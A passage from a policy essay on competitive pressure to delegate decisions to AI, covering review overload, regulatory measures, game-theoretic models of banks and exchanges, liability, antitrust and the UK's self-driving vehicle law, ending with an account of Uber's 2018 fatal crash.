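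*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed with the help of AI. By April 2026 the total number of changes had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing.

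Of every 100 changes before the expansion, about 39 received a human comment. The later figures imply that those 100 changes had grown to about 310, of which about 65 received a comment. A manager who counted only reviews would have seen an improvement, because people were reviewing more changes in detail, but the amount of code they skipped or approved without comment had quadrupled.

The share of changes the company had to reverse did not rise afterwards, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality, though this measure would miss faults nobody had found yet. The pressure came from an internal target, and He and colleagues did not examine whether competitors had prompted that target.

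Reviewers may also relax with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, but they acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved. Better code would justify more approvals and need fewer comments.

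### When oversight can work

The case for oversight is that these failures come from poor working conditions, which organisations can change. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) say reviewers need the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest a system's output. They also need authority, because an officer who expects a reprimand for slowing the queue has little real power to refuse.

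Some studies support this view. NERDS, a Danish research group, reports that recruiters produced candidate lists that were fairer to women and men than those an AI system produced alone, and that more deliberation made the lists fairer. Recruiters who worked through the system's recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves produced the fairest lists. In a medical trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that doctors were simply adopting a chatbot's assessments, but could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't just deferring to the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

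*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers make their own judgement before seeing the system's, and give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. It also advises employers to limit workloads and audit a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed with the system. All of this takes time, which competition makes harder to spare. Tomašev and colleagues borrow from management the idea of a span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They argue that organisations need to establish how many AI agents one person can oversee without too much fatigue or error, and that critical tasks may justify closer and costlier supervision.

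### What a regulator could measure

Counting how often reviewers overrule a system can badly mislead a regulator, though some official guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong, and two reviewers each overrule 5% of its decisions. A perfect reviewer overrules the 50 wrong ones, leaving no errors. A careless reviewer who overrules 50 at random will, on average, correct 2.5 errors and reverse 47.5 good decisions, leaving 95 errors, nearly twice as many as the system would have made alone.

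Beck and colleagues' experiment suggests better measures. They recorded undercorrection, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, and overcorrection, the share of correct suggestions that people rejected. A regulator needs both, because a reviewer who rejects every suggestion will catch every error. It could measure both by slipping cases with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary queue. The cases should include misapplied rules as well as typing errors. Otherwise, a bank could pass with reviewers who notice only obvious mistakes.

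If reviewers record a judgement before they see the system's advice, the regulator can also count how often they switch from a correct answer to a wrong one because of that advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes this as a way to separate automation bias from other kinds of error. The regulator could then compare the results of people and the system together with those of each alone. Requiring reviewers to sign off on decisions is not a safeguard if they don't improve the results.

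Ordinary records contain other signs, including time per case, cases per reviewer and long unbroken runs of approvals. Yu and colleagues suggest sending such runs for a second inspection. A regulator could also ask whether managers reversed reviewers' refusals, and whether anyone who refused often lost pay or was moved. It would have to repeat the tests as the number of cases rose, since reviewers who perform well with three minutes per case may not do so with 36 seconds.

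### Justifying the system before relying on a reviewer

Green proposes that agencies provide this kind of evidence before they adopt an algorithm for important decisions. An agency would first have to explain in writing why using the algorithm was appropriate at all. Green would rule out some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the algorithm was. For other uses, whether the algorithm was appropriate would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

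Green would let an algorithm decide mostly on its own if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. In cases between these two, people would decide by default, and the agency could use the algorithm only if experiments showed that it improved their decisions. Researchers would run these experiments first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the system. Green would presume that oversight doesn't work until an agency showed that it did, and would require monitoring after launch.

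The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report before the agency could use the system. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's approval. State and federal agencies could publish their proposals, invite comments and respond to them.

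Green's process would bring an agency much closer to deliberate delegation than a rule that merely adds a reviewer. Officials would have to defend the choice to automate, and a body with the authority to refuse would decide in public. The process would also cause delay, which can be harmful if the existing human decisions are worse than the algorithm's, and voters and councillors may approve a bad system or reject a good one. But Green designed it for government agencies. A bank that spent a year testing its loan officers' oversight could lose borrowers to a rival that had launched without tests.

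## Which rules reduce the pressure to delegate?

Rules reduce the pressure to delegate when they change what a bank gains by delegating decisions to AI or what it loses by holding back. For example, if the law requires all banks to test how well their loan officers oversee the AI, a bank that spends a year on those tests doesn't lose borrowers to a rival that would otherwise have skipped them. A rule that only requires a bank to record its reasons for delegating doesn't change these gains or losses.

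### One rule for every competitor

In the prisoner's dilemma, a law that stops both banks from delegating gives each a payoff of 3 instead of 2. A fine has the same effect if it is larger than 1, the amount a bank gains by delegating. But banks respond to the fine they expect to pay, so if inspectors catch only a quarter of the banks that delegate, the fine has to exceed 4.

The law must also cover whatever the banks compete on, including how little time they give their reviewers. It could set a minimum review time per application, or a minimum score for reviewers on test cases that the regulator hides among the real applications.

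People don't always vote for a common rule that would help them. *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2015) describes two earlier experiments. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) let people in a prisoner's dilemma vote to fine anyone who defected alone. Only about half of the groups adopted the fine, though those that did earned more. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2013) offered a fine that lowered every payoff but hit defectors hardest, and only about half of the participants voted for it. But when people could vote again before each of five rounds, just two of 20 groups were still playing the original game by the end. A regulator that polls an industry on a common rule should be wary of a single "no" vote, and might learn more from a second vote after a trial period.

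### Making speed worth less

A regulator can also leave banks free to delegate but remove the advantage of speed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the AI system's bad loans cost a bank 1, but its speed wins customers worth 2 from the rival. If every bank had to answer exactly two weeks after an application, a bank would no longer win customers by using AI to decide faster.

| | B keeps the decision | B delegates |
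|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the decision** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A delegates** | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |

Each bank now does better by keeping its loan officers, although the rule doesn't mention AI. In the industry where the AI system makes better loans than the officers do, a bank under the same rule would get 3 by delegating and 2 by not delegating, so both banks would still delegate. The regulator wouldn't need to know which industry it was dealing with, because the waiting period would only end delegation that benefited banks through speed alone, not delegation that led to better loans. The wait would hurt borrowers who need money quickly, such as a shopkeeper who can't wait two weeks to replace a broken freezer.

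The batch auctions that Budish and colleagues proposed would do something similar for share trading. Suppose ten equally fast firms are trading, and one has offered to sell 100 shares at $10.00 each when news raises their value to $10.05 each. Under continuous trading, the seller's cancellation has to reach the exchange before the other nine firms' attempts to buy, so nine times out of ten it arrives too late and the seller loses $5. Firms that regularly post offers recover such losses by giving everyone slightly worse prices.

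In a batch auction, the exchange instead collects sealed orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then finds the price at which supply meets demand. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) gives an example in which the highest bid is for 20 shares at 10.00 and the lowest offer is 50 shares at the same price, so 20 shares trade at 10.00 and 30 stay on offer. If two sellers had each offered 25 of the 50 shares, each would have sold 10. The exchange divides trades in proportion to order size, so it makes no difference which seller's order arrived a microsecond earlier.

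When the news arrives in this market, the seller of the 100 shares usually has time to withdraw the old offer before the auction. If the seller doesn't, the nine other firms all bid for the same shares. A firm that bids $10.01 loses to one that bids $10.02, so the price rises to about $10.05 and nobody makes much from the seller's delay. A firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster than the rest can benefit only from news that breaks in the last 10 millionths of a second before the auction. If auctions are a tenth of a second apart, that is one piece of news in 10,000.

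To also remove the pressure against having a person approve each order, the exchange would have to wait at least as long as a person needs to judge one, which could be minutes. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) identifies two drawbacks of batching, the forced wait and the uncertainty about whether an order will go through. A longer interval would worsen at least the wait.

### What happened when exchanges slowed trading

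The best evidence comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which gave up batch auctions in March 2020. Until then, it was the only large market that relied mainly on them, and it held one every five seconds. According to the Taipei Times (2020), the exchange switched to continuous trading because it expected this to be more efficient and to give traders more information before they traded.

Indriawan and colleagues studied the 100 largest companies on the exchange over the nine months around the switch. The pandemic was unsettling markets at the same time, so they used South Korean shares as a comparison. After the switch, traders who posted offers lost more to others who traded against their outdated prices, and the overall cost of trading rose. In less traded shares, a fall in other costs offset the increase. Trading volume also rose, probably because of the races. Some measures of how accurately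 prices reflected information improved and others worsened.

Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about costs. Using Hong Kong as the comparison, it finds that continuous trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made prices more stable. Citadel Securities is a trading firm with a stake in the answer, and Indriawan and colleagues chose South Korea as their comparison partly because its pandemic response resembled Taiwan's, so their result deserves more weight. But it still comes from one switch in one country, and neither study examined whether slower trading kept people involved in decisions.

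In the European Union, traders can choose batch auctions that last a few milliseconds and run alongside continuous trading. The auctions' share of turnover rose from 3.1% in 2022 to 6.2% in 2025, according to ESMA's *Call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026). Some market participants have told ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, that the auctions attract business because they reduce the race for speed. Others suspect that traders moved to them because of a new cap on trading in "dark" venues, which don't display orders in advance. A stakeholder group that advises ESMA (2026) doubts this, because the auctions have grown about as fast in Britain, which has dropped its cap. It adds that the auctions vary randomly in length, which removes the fast traders' advantage. The auctions' growth suggests that some investors want to avoid the race, but traders still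 compete on speed in the continuous market.

American exchanges have done less. IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports, and Cboe won approval in 2021 to hold batch auctions on one of its smaller exchanges. No major exchange has replaced continuous trading with batch auctions, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024).

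Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, attribute this reluctance to how exchanges make money. American exchanges charge only about $0.0001 per share for a trade, but they also sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. These sales earned them an estimated $675 million to $790 million in 2015, and perhaps $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion in 2022. In the model, an exchange that adopted batch auctions alone would win business and could charge more for trades. If the others copied it, competition would push fees back down, and none of them could sell speed any more. The exchanges therefore face their own prisoner's dilemma, and the race for speed continues because they all hold back from adopting batch auctions.

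Budish and colleagues conclude that a legal mandate would work, but that regulators might only need to reward the first exchange to switch, for example by barring others from copying it for a short period. A similar conflict of interest could arise in lending, where a comparison website that charges banks extra to advertise instant decisions has little reason to introduce a common waiting period.

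### Making the delegator pay for harm

Liability changes the payoffs by making an organisation that delegates a decision pay for the resulting harm. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, each bank's AI system wrongly refuses loans, which costs the rejected borrowers 1.5, and the bank has to compensate them. If its rival keeps its loan officers, a bank now gets 2.5 by delegating and 3 by keeping its own. If its rival delegates, it gets 0.5 by delegating and 1 by keeping them. Both banks therefore keep their officers. The law doesn't have to ban delegation, and a bank whose system did no harm could still use it.

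Full compensation doesn't always end the pressure to delegate, however. In the industry where both banks gain from a good AI system, a bank gains 2 by delegating the decision instead of keeping it, whatever its rival does. If each bank's system also does 1.5 of harm to rejected applicants and the bank compensates them, it still gains 0.5. So both banks delegate, and each ends up with 1.5 instead of the 2 it would have had if neither did. This happens because half of each bank's gain comes at its rival's expense, and a company doesn't have to compensate its rival for winning customers lawfully. Liability has protected the applicants but put the banks in a prisoner's dilemma, so they would now welcome a common rule.

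Liability's deterrent effect also depends on injured people bringing successful claims. If only one in four wrongly refused borrowers won a claim, a bank that caused harm of 1.5 would expect to pay less than 0.4, which wouldn't outweigh a gain of 1. Borrowers may not know that a system refused them, or be able to prove that a loan officer would have approved them. A lender with few assets may take the risk anyway, because it can't lose more than it owns. Insurance also weakens the deterrent, unless insurers charge more for worse systems.

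The EU's revised Product Liability Directive strengthens liability for software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 by letting people claim for damage caused by a defect without proving that anyone was careless. But it mainly makes the manufacturer liable, not the organisation that chose to delegate, and it covers injuries and damage to property or data, not a wrongly refused loan. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a separate proposal to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI.

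Liability can even add to the pressure to delegate. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm, because the tugs lacked working radios that would have warned their crews. The owners were liable even though most tug companies didn't supply radios. By the same reasoning, a hospital could one day be liable for leaving a diagnosis to a doctor when an AI system would have been more accurate. Such liability would be desirable if the system was better. But if courts treated adoption by rivals as evidence of what a careful hospital does, a practice that hospitals adopted out of fear could become a legal standard.

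### Promises that bind only if others join

Competitors can sometimes limit delegation without waiting for a legislature by making a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back that binds only once enough rivals have made the same promise. In the prisoner's dilemma with two banks, the promise would bind only if both sign. A bank that signs gets 3 if its rival also signs and 2 if its rival doesn't, while a bank that refuses gets 2 either way. Signing can't make a bank worse off, so it can sign without trusting its rival. But a court or regulator must enforce the promise once both have signed.

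With more banks, the threshold matters. Suppose ten banks each earn 2 if all of them delegate. Each bank that keeps its loan officers gives up 1 but adds 0.2 to every bank's earnings, including its own, perhaps because borrowers trust the industry more. A bank that held back alone would lose 0.8, but each would earn 3 if all ten held back. The table shows the earnings when just enough banks sign to meet the threshold.

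| Signatures needed | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| **6** | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| **8** | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| **10** | 3.0 | No outsiders |

Schelling's k is six here, the smallest number of banks that can gain by holding back together. If the threshold is eight and exactly eight have signed, no member wants to leave, because the agreement would lapse and that bank's earnings would fall from 2.6 to 2. But every bank would rather be one of the two outsiders, so all of them may wait for others to sign. Requiring all ten banks to sign prevents free riding, but it lets a single bank block the agreement or demand a payment for joining.

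One solution is to give the benefits of restraint only to those who take part. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with groups of five. In one game, each person could pay 5 to give everyone in the group 2. If all five paid, each ended up with 10. If only one person didn't pay, that person ended up with 13, and if nobody paid, each ended up with 5. In a second game, people who didn't pay received nothing from the others' payments, and paying cost 7 instead of 5. A person then did better by paying if at least three others paid, and if everyone paid, each ended up with 8.

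The groups voted on which game to play. Every group that chose the members-only game cooperated fully, but half of the groups stayed with the prisoner's dilemma, apparently because it could pay 10, and they earned less. When the researchers removed the extra cost, so that both games could pay 10, all the groups soon switched. An industry might therefore reject a workable agreement because it hopes for a better one that won't hold.

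The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, took effect only after at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the relevant chemicals had joined, and it restricted members' trade in those chemicals with outsiders. A group of banks could similarly encourage others to join by offering a quality mark that borrowers valued, although this would attract fewer members than the threat of losing access to a market.

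According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), the Anthropic Institute wrote in 2026 that it expected Anthropic would slow down or temporarily pause development if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. Fortune (2026) notes that the petition called for the tools that would make a slowdown possible, not for any company to slow down immediately. Neither the Institute's statement nor the petition is a full conditional commitment yet, because no one has set a binding threshold.

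### How quickly must cheating come to light?

Competitors who meet repeatedly can sometimes sustain restraint without a court. In the prisoner's dilemma, a bank has to value next year's earnings at least half as much as this year's, but that figure assumes that its rival notices cheating within a year and then delegates for good. Slower detection raises it. Let w be the weight a bank gives to the next period's earnings compared with this period's. A bank that never cheats earns 3 in every period, for a total of:

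3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)

If its rival notices after one period, a bank that cheats gets 4 once and 2 from then on:

4 + 2w + 2w² + … = 4 + 2w/(1 − w)

Multiplying both totals by (1 − w) shows that restraint is at least as good if 3 ≥ 4 − 2w, or w ≥ 0.5. If the rival needs two periods to notice, the cheat gets 4 twice:

4 + 4w + 2w² + 2w³ + … = 4 + 4w + 2w²/(1 − w)

Restraint is then at least as good if 3 ≥ 4 − 2w², which requires w² to be at least 0.5 and w to be at least about 0.71. Each further period of delay raises the exponent on w by one, so the bank needs a weight of about 0.84 after four periods and 0.93 after ten.

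If a period is a year, ordinary interest rates alone give a weight of around 0.95, which is enough in all these cases. But the weight also reflects the chance that the contest continues. A bank that sees a 40% chance that a takeover or a new technology will end the contest within a year has a weight of about 0.57. It would honour the understanding if its rival could detect cheating within one year, but not if detection took two.

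Detection may also be uncertain. In a formula from Dasdan, cheating in any one period is detected with probability q, and restraint holds with these payoffs if w is at least 1/(1 + q). The weight must be at least 0.67 if the chance of detection is 50%, and at least 0.91 if it is 10%. The formula assumes no false alarms. In practice, a bank might answer faster because it hired more loan officers, and a rival that mistook this for delegation could end the restraint.

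Public registers and published assessments therefore have a use besides making officials think. An accurate register doesn't change what a bank earns in any one year, but it shortens the time a bank can delegate unnoticed. Random inspections do the same for banks that leave systems off the register.

### When restraint looks like a cartel

An agreement between competitors to hold back can be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Felstead argues that a joint pause in AI development could count as such an agreement.

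Even if a court considered the reasons, it might not accept safety as one. An American engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead concedes that courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the market, but a company's lawyers may not want to test this when losing could mean triple damages.

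Felstead applies this to a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a safety test, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself, the legal risk is low, but rivals are unlikely to follow. The risk is high if the developers sign an agreement with one another, and moderate if each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor. The commitments, notifications and checks that make a pause credible would also help a prosecutor prove an agreement.

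Uncertainty about antitrust law can be enough to deter companies from cooperating. Just Security reports that employees of leading AI developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries as a main reason for not collaborating more on security. American authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires companies to stop at defined thresholds, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Two banks that want to keep their loan officers would likewise be safer asking for a law than agreeing between themselves, especially if their agreement also kept borrowers waiting.

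Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between companies to show restraint, because customers can lose more than they gain. In 2015 the Dutch authority objected to a plan by supermarkets and poultry producers to sell only chicken raised to higher welfare standards. It found that shoppers valued the improvements at 82 cents a kilogram but would have to pay €1.46 more. An authority could assess an agreement between lenders in the same way, by weighing what borrowers would gain from human decisions against the delay and the cost of extra staff.

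### Laxer jurisdictions and excluded entrants

A national law binds every competitor only if none of them can escape it. Two countries may both prefer that people decide on loans, but each may fear that lenders will move to the other if it acts alone. The countries then face the same kind of competitive pressure as the banks. The risk depends partly on how a country defines who must comply. Banks can escape a law that covers only those with headquarters in the country by moving their headquarters, but a law that covers loans to residents applies to foreign banks too. The EU's AI Act takes the second approach to some extent, because it applies to foreign organisations when people use their systems' output in the EU.

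That approach works less well when customers can move too, as in financial markets. Some members of ESMA's stakeholder group worry that companies will list their shares outside the EU if its main exchanges keep losing business to other ways of trading, including batch auctions. The group as a whole didn't agree, and these members' worry isn't evidence that companies are leaving. Taiwan's switch brought it into line with other large exchanges, but its stated reasons don't show that it feared losing business to them.

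Established firms can also use a common rule to keep out newcomers. Suppose every lender has to employ at least ten loan officers, which costs £500,000 a year. That adds £5 to the cost of each loan for a bank that makes 100,000 loans a year, but £500 for a new lender that makes 1,000. If the rule instead set a minimum review time per application, it would cost both lenders about the same per loan.

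A ban on automated lending would do more damage, because it would exclude a newcomer whose only advantage was a better system. Lawmakers could exempt any lender whose system outperformed loan officers in an independent test, as long as the established banks didn't set the test. They could also give the ban an expiry date, so that banks would have to show the pressure still existed before lawmakers renewed it.

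## How could the choice be made for self-driving vehicles?

Britain has written rules for self-driving cars before any are in ordinary use. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) lets the transport secretary decide which vehicles may drive themselves and where, and makes a company responsible for how they drive. The Act's authorisation provisions were still not in force in June 2026, but its text shows how far a law can go towards making delegation deliberate. A deliberate choice requires the authority to refuse, a weighing of alternatives, reasons that don't depend on rivals, and a way to reverse the decision.

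### When does a car drive itself?

A car passes the Act's self-driving test if its developer intends it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is watching the car or the road so that they can intervene immediately. A taxi with a safety driver is therefore not legally self-driving, even if the driver rarely touches the wheel. The result also depends on place and conditions, so the same car could pass on a dry motorway and fail on a narrow street in snow.

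The transport secretary can authorise a single vehicle or a whole type. Each authorisation must specify the feature that does the driving, how people switch it on and off, and where and when it works. It must also state whether the vehicle needs a "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could take over but isn't driving.

The transport secretary can't authorise any self-driving vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. A revised statement takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects. A later government could therefore weaken the standard without a vote in Parliament, unless one of the Houses chose to object.

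### Who answers for the driving

According to the official *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), authorisation changes who is legally responsible for how a vehicle behaves. Suppose a woman is reading in the driving seat when her authorised car runs a red light. She commits no offence, because she is only the user-in-charge. The company behind the system, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, can face a financial penalty or an order to compensate people. If nobody in the car can take over, a licensed operator must also deal with problems during the journey.

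The woman still has some duties. She would break the law if she were drunk, because her immunity covers how the car drives, not her own condition. The car may also signal her to take over, but it must give her enough time to prepare and must remain safe if she doesn't respond. Her immunity generally ends when that time runs out.

The Act doesn't hold people responsible for driving that they aren't expected to watch. This avoids the problem that Green found in many oversight policies, which hold a person responsible for failing to correct a system that someone else chose.

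### How safe is safe enough?

The UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (17 June 2026) contains a draft of the ten safety principles. They include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, interacting safely with emergency services and staying within the limits of the car's design. Together they set a minimum standard of being as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

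Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard. The government replied that nobody had defined one, and that a higher standard would add to the requirements in a planned UN regulation and delay authorisations that might save lives. In a separate consultation on an earlier government's plans, 56% of respondents favoured the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it.

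The government also rejected a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one. A short calculation supports this for deaths. If driverless cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, who cause r deaths per mile, the chance that they would cover n miles without a death is about:

e^(−rn)

That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so a fleet has to drive 3/r miles without a death before anyone can be fairly confident that it is safer. British roads have about five deaths per billion vehicle miles, which makes 3/r about 600 million miles. A hundred taxis that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take 120 years to drive that far. Injuries are much more common, so evidence about them is available sooner.

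Inspectors will therefore judge behaviour instead, much as driving examiners do. As with any driving test, a car can behave well for the examiner and still mishandle a rare situation.

The standard should depend on how safe the cars are, not on how fast other countries are moving. Most of the government's reasoning meets this condition, because saving lives sooner is a benefit whatever other countries do. But the draft also favours international alignment because it lowers the cost of entering the market, and the UK government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* aims to make Britain "the trialling destination of choice for industry". That aim involves competing with other countries, though nothing in the draft shows that it lowered the standard.

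### A city can refuse once

A company that wants to run driverless taxis will also need a permit. Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* records that the part of the Act covering these permits took effect on 15 May 2026. The minister Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* that the permits would support safety and economic growth.

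The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), a national body, handles the permits, but it can't grant one for a taxi-like service in England without the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. If the authority refuses, the application ends. According to the UK government's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), an authority may consider matters such as local transport plans, parking and empty cars cruising between trips. It doesn't have to assess how well the car drives, which is a job for national inspectors.

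However, the authority has only six weeks to answer. If it doesn't reply, or refuses without written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. The failed Washington bill contained a similar clause. The British guidance encourages companies to talk to councils before the six weeks begin. This helps, but a council with no transport specialists could still delegate the driving on its streets to AI by missing the deadline.

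Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, with a licensed driver in every car. In *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, Popa (2026) explains that the companies used ordinary private hire licences, which require a driver, and that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the new permit process. In *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, Kersley (2026) also blames technical problems and infighting at Transport for London, the city's transport authority, for the delay.

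Transport for London (TfL) will have one opportunity to refuse each service. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that the government should transfer the permit power to TfL, which had not yet published the criteria it would use. The committee also wants TfL to be able to withdraw permits and limit fleet sizes, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). Without those powers, the city has to rely on a national agency if it comes to regret consenting to a service.

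### Review, withdrawal and expiry

Once the first authorisation takes effect, the transport secretary must report every year on how authorised cars perform and whether they meet the safety principles. Under the powers the UK Parliament granted, the transport secretary can also suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation between reports if the vehicle commits even one traffic infraction, if the requirements are breached, or if the vehicle no longer passes the self-driving test. The transport secretary can suspend an authorisation on suspicion while an inquiry is under way.

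These grounds are mostly about how the car drives. They wouldn't help a government that concluded, ten years later, that the cars drove well but had filled the streets with traffic and put buses out of business. Permits for passenger services expire, which gives the government a chance to reconsider. Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* reports that permits can last up to five years, and about 12 to 18 months for the first pilots. The Act sets no time limit on a vehicle's authorisation, so a privately owned self-driving car could keep its status indefinitely.

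The government intends to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. Until then, pilot schemes rely on a 2018 law that allows the government to list vehicles that can drive themselves safely.

### Germany, the UN and the United States

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021. A company needs a permit for the vehicle from the federal motor transport authority, and separate approval of the area from an authority in the state where the vehicle will run. A vehicle approved for a Hamburg suburb therefore needs another approval to run in the centre of Munich. A human technical supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve unusual manoeuvres, but doesn't have to watch it constantly.

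The planned UN regulation on automated driving would give countries a common standard, requiring manufacturers to manage safety systematically, monitor their vehicles on the road and present a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk. In June 2026 the UK government expected it to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it. A common standard would make it harder for manufacturers to play countries off against each other, but each country or city would still have to decide whether it wanted driverless taxis at all.

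In the United States, the federal government regulates how companies build vehicles, and the states regulate how people use them. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency has to approve an automated driving system before it goes on the road. A federal order, which the government loosened in 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes. Manufacturers can seek an exemption to leave out equipment that federal standards require, such as some of the controls for a human driver, in up to 2,500 vehicles a year. A House proposal from early 2026 would raise that limit to 90,000 and require companies to document their case for safety.

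State rules differ widely. California has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment, and a company needs further permission to charge for rides. Since July 2026, police there have been able to send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Texas had no comparable permit until a 2025 law required state authorisation for commercial vehicles without a driver. Companies get this authorisation largely by certifying their own vehicles. Texan cities can't impose their own rules.

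### Uber removed a safety layer to run more cars

Arizona had even fewer requirements at the time of Uber's fatal crash in Tempe in March 2018. The fullest account of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board is a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't assign legal blame.

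The car's sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then at different times as an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

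With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if that could prevent the crash entirely. Uber relied on the operator to intervene otherwise. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

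Two earlier decisions had removed other safeguards. Uber switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during tests because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Simulations by Volvo suggest that the braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict by changing the frequency of its radars so that both systems could operate at once.

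Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one in the autumn of 2017. Until then, one watched the road while the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber said that a new tablet made recording simple enough for one person, and that the change let it put more test cars on the road. The investigators concluded that the cut gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a second person who might have spotted a hazard. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the footage.

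The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors, but not competition with Waymo. The claim that Uber cut corners because it was behind comes from journalists' accounts of its deadlines and staff. This is plausible, since more cars collect more miles, but a careless company with no rivals could have made the same decisions.

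The failure of oversight is easier to establish. Arizona didn't require Uber to apply for permission to test, so nobody outside the company considered whether one operator was enough. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, most of them minor, and that state bodies had collected no safety information from the companies. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the fatal crash, it used two operators per car and a maximum speed of 25 mph, so it had been able to afford the safer arrangement, at least on a small scale.

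### Cruise and the permit that California took back

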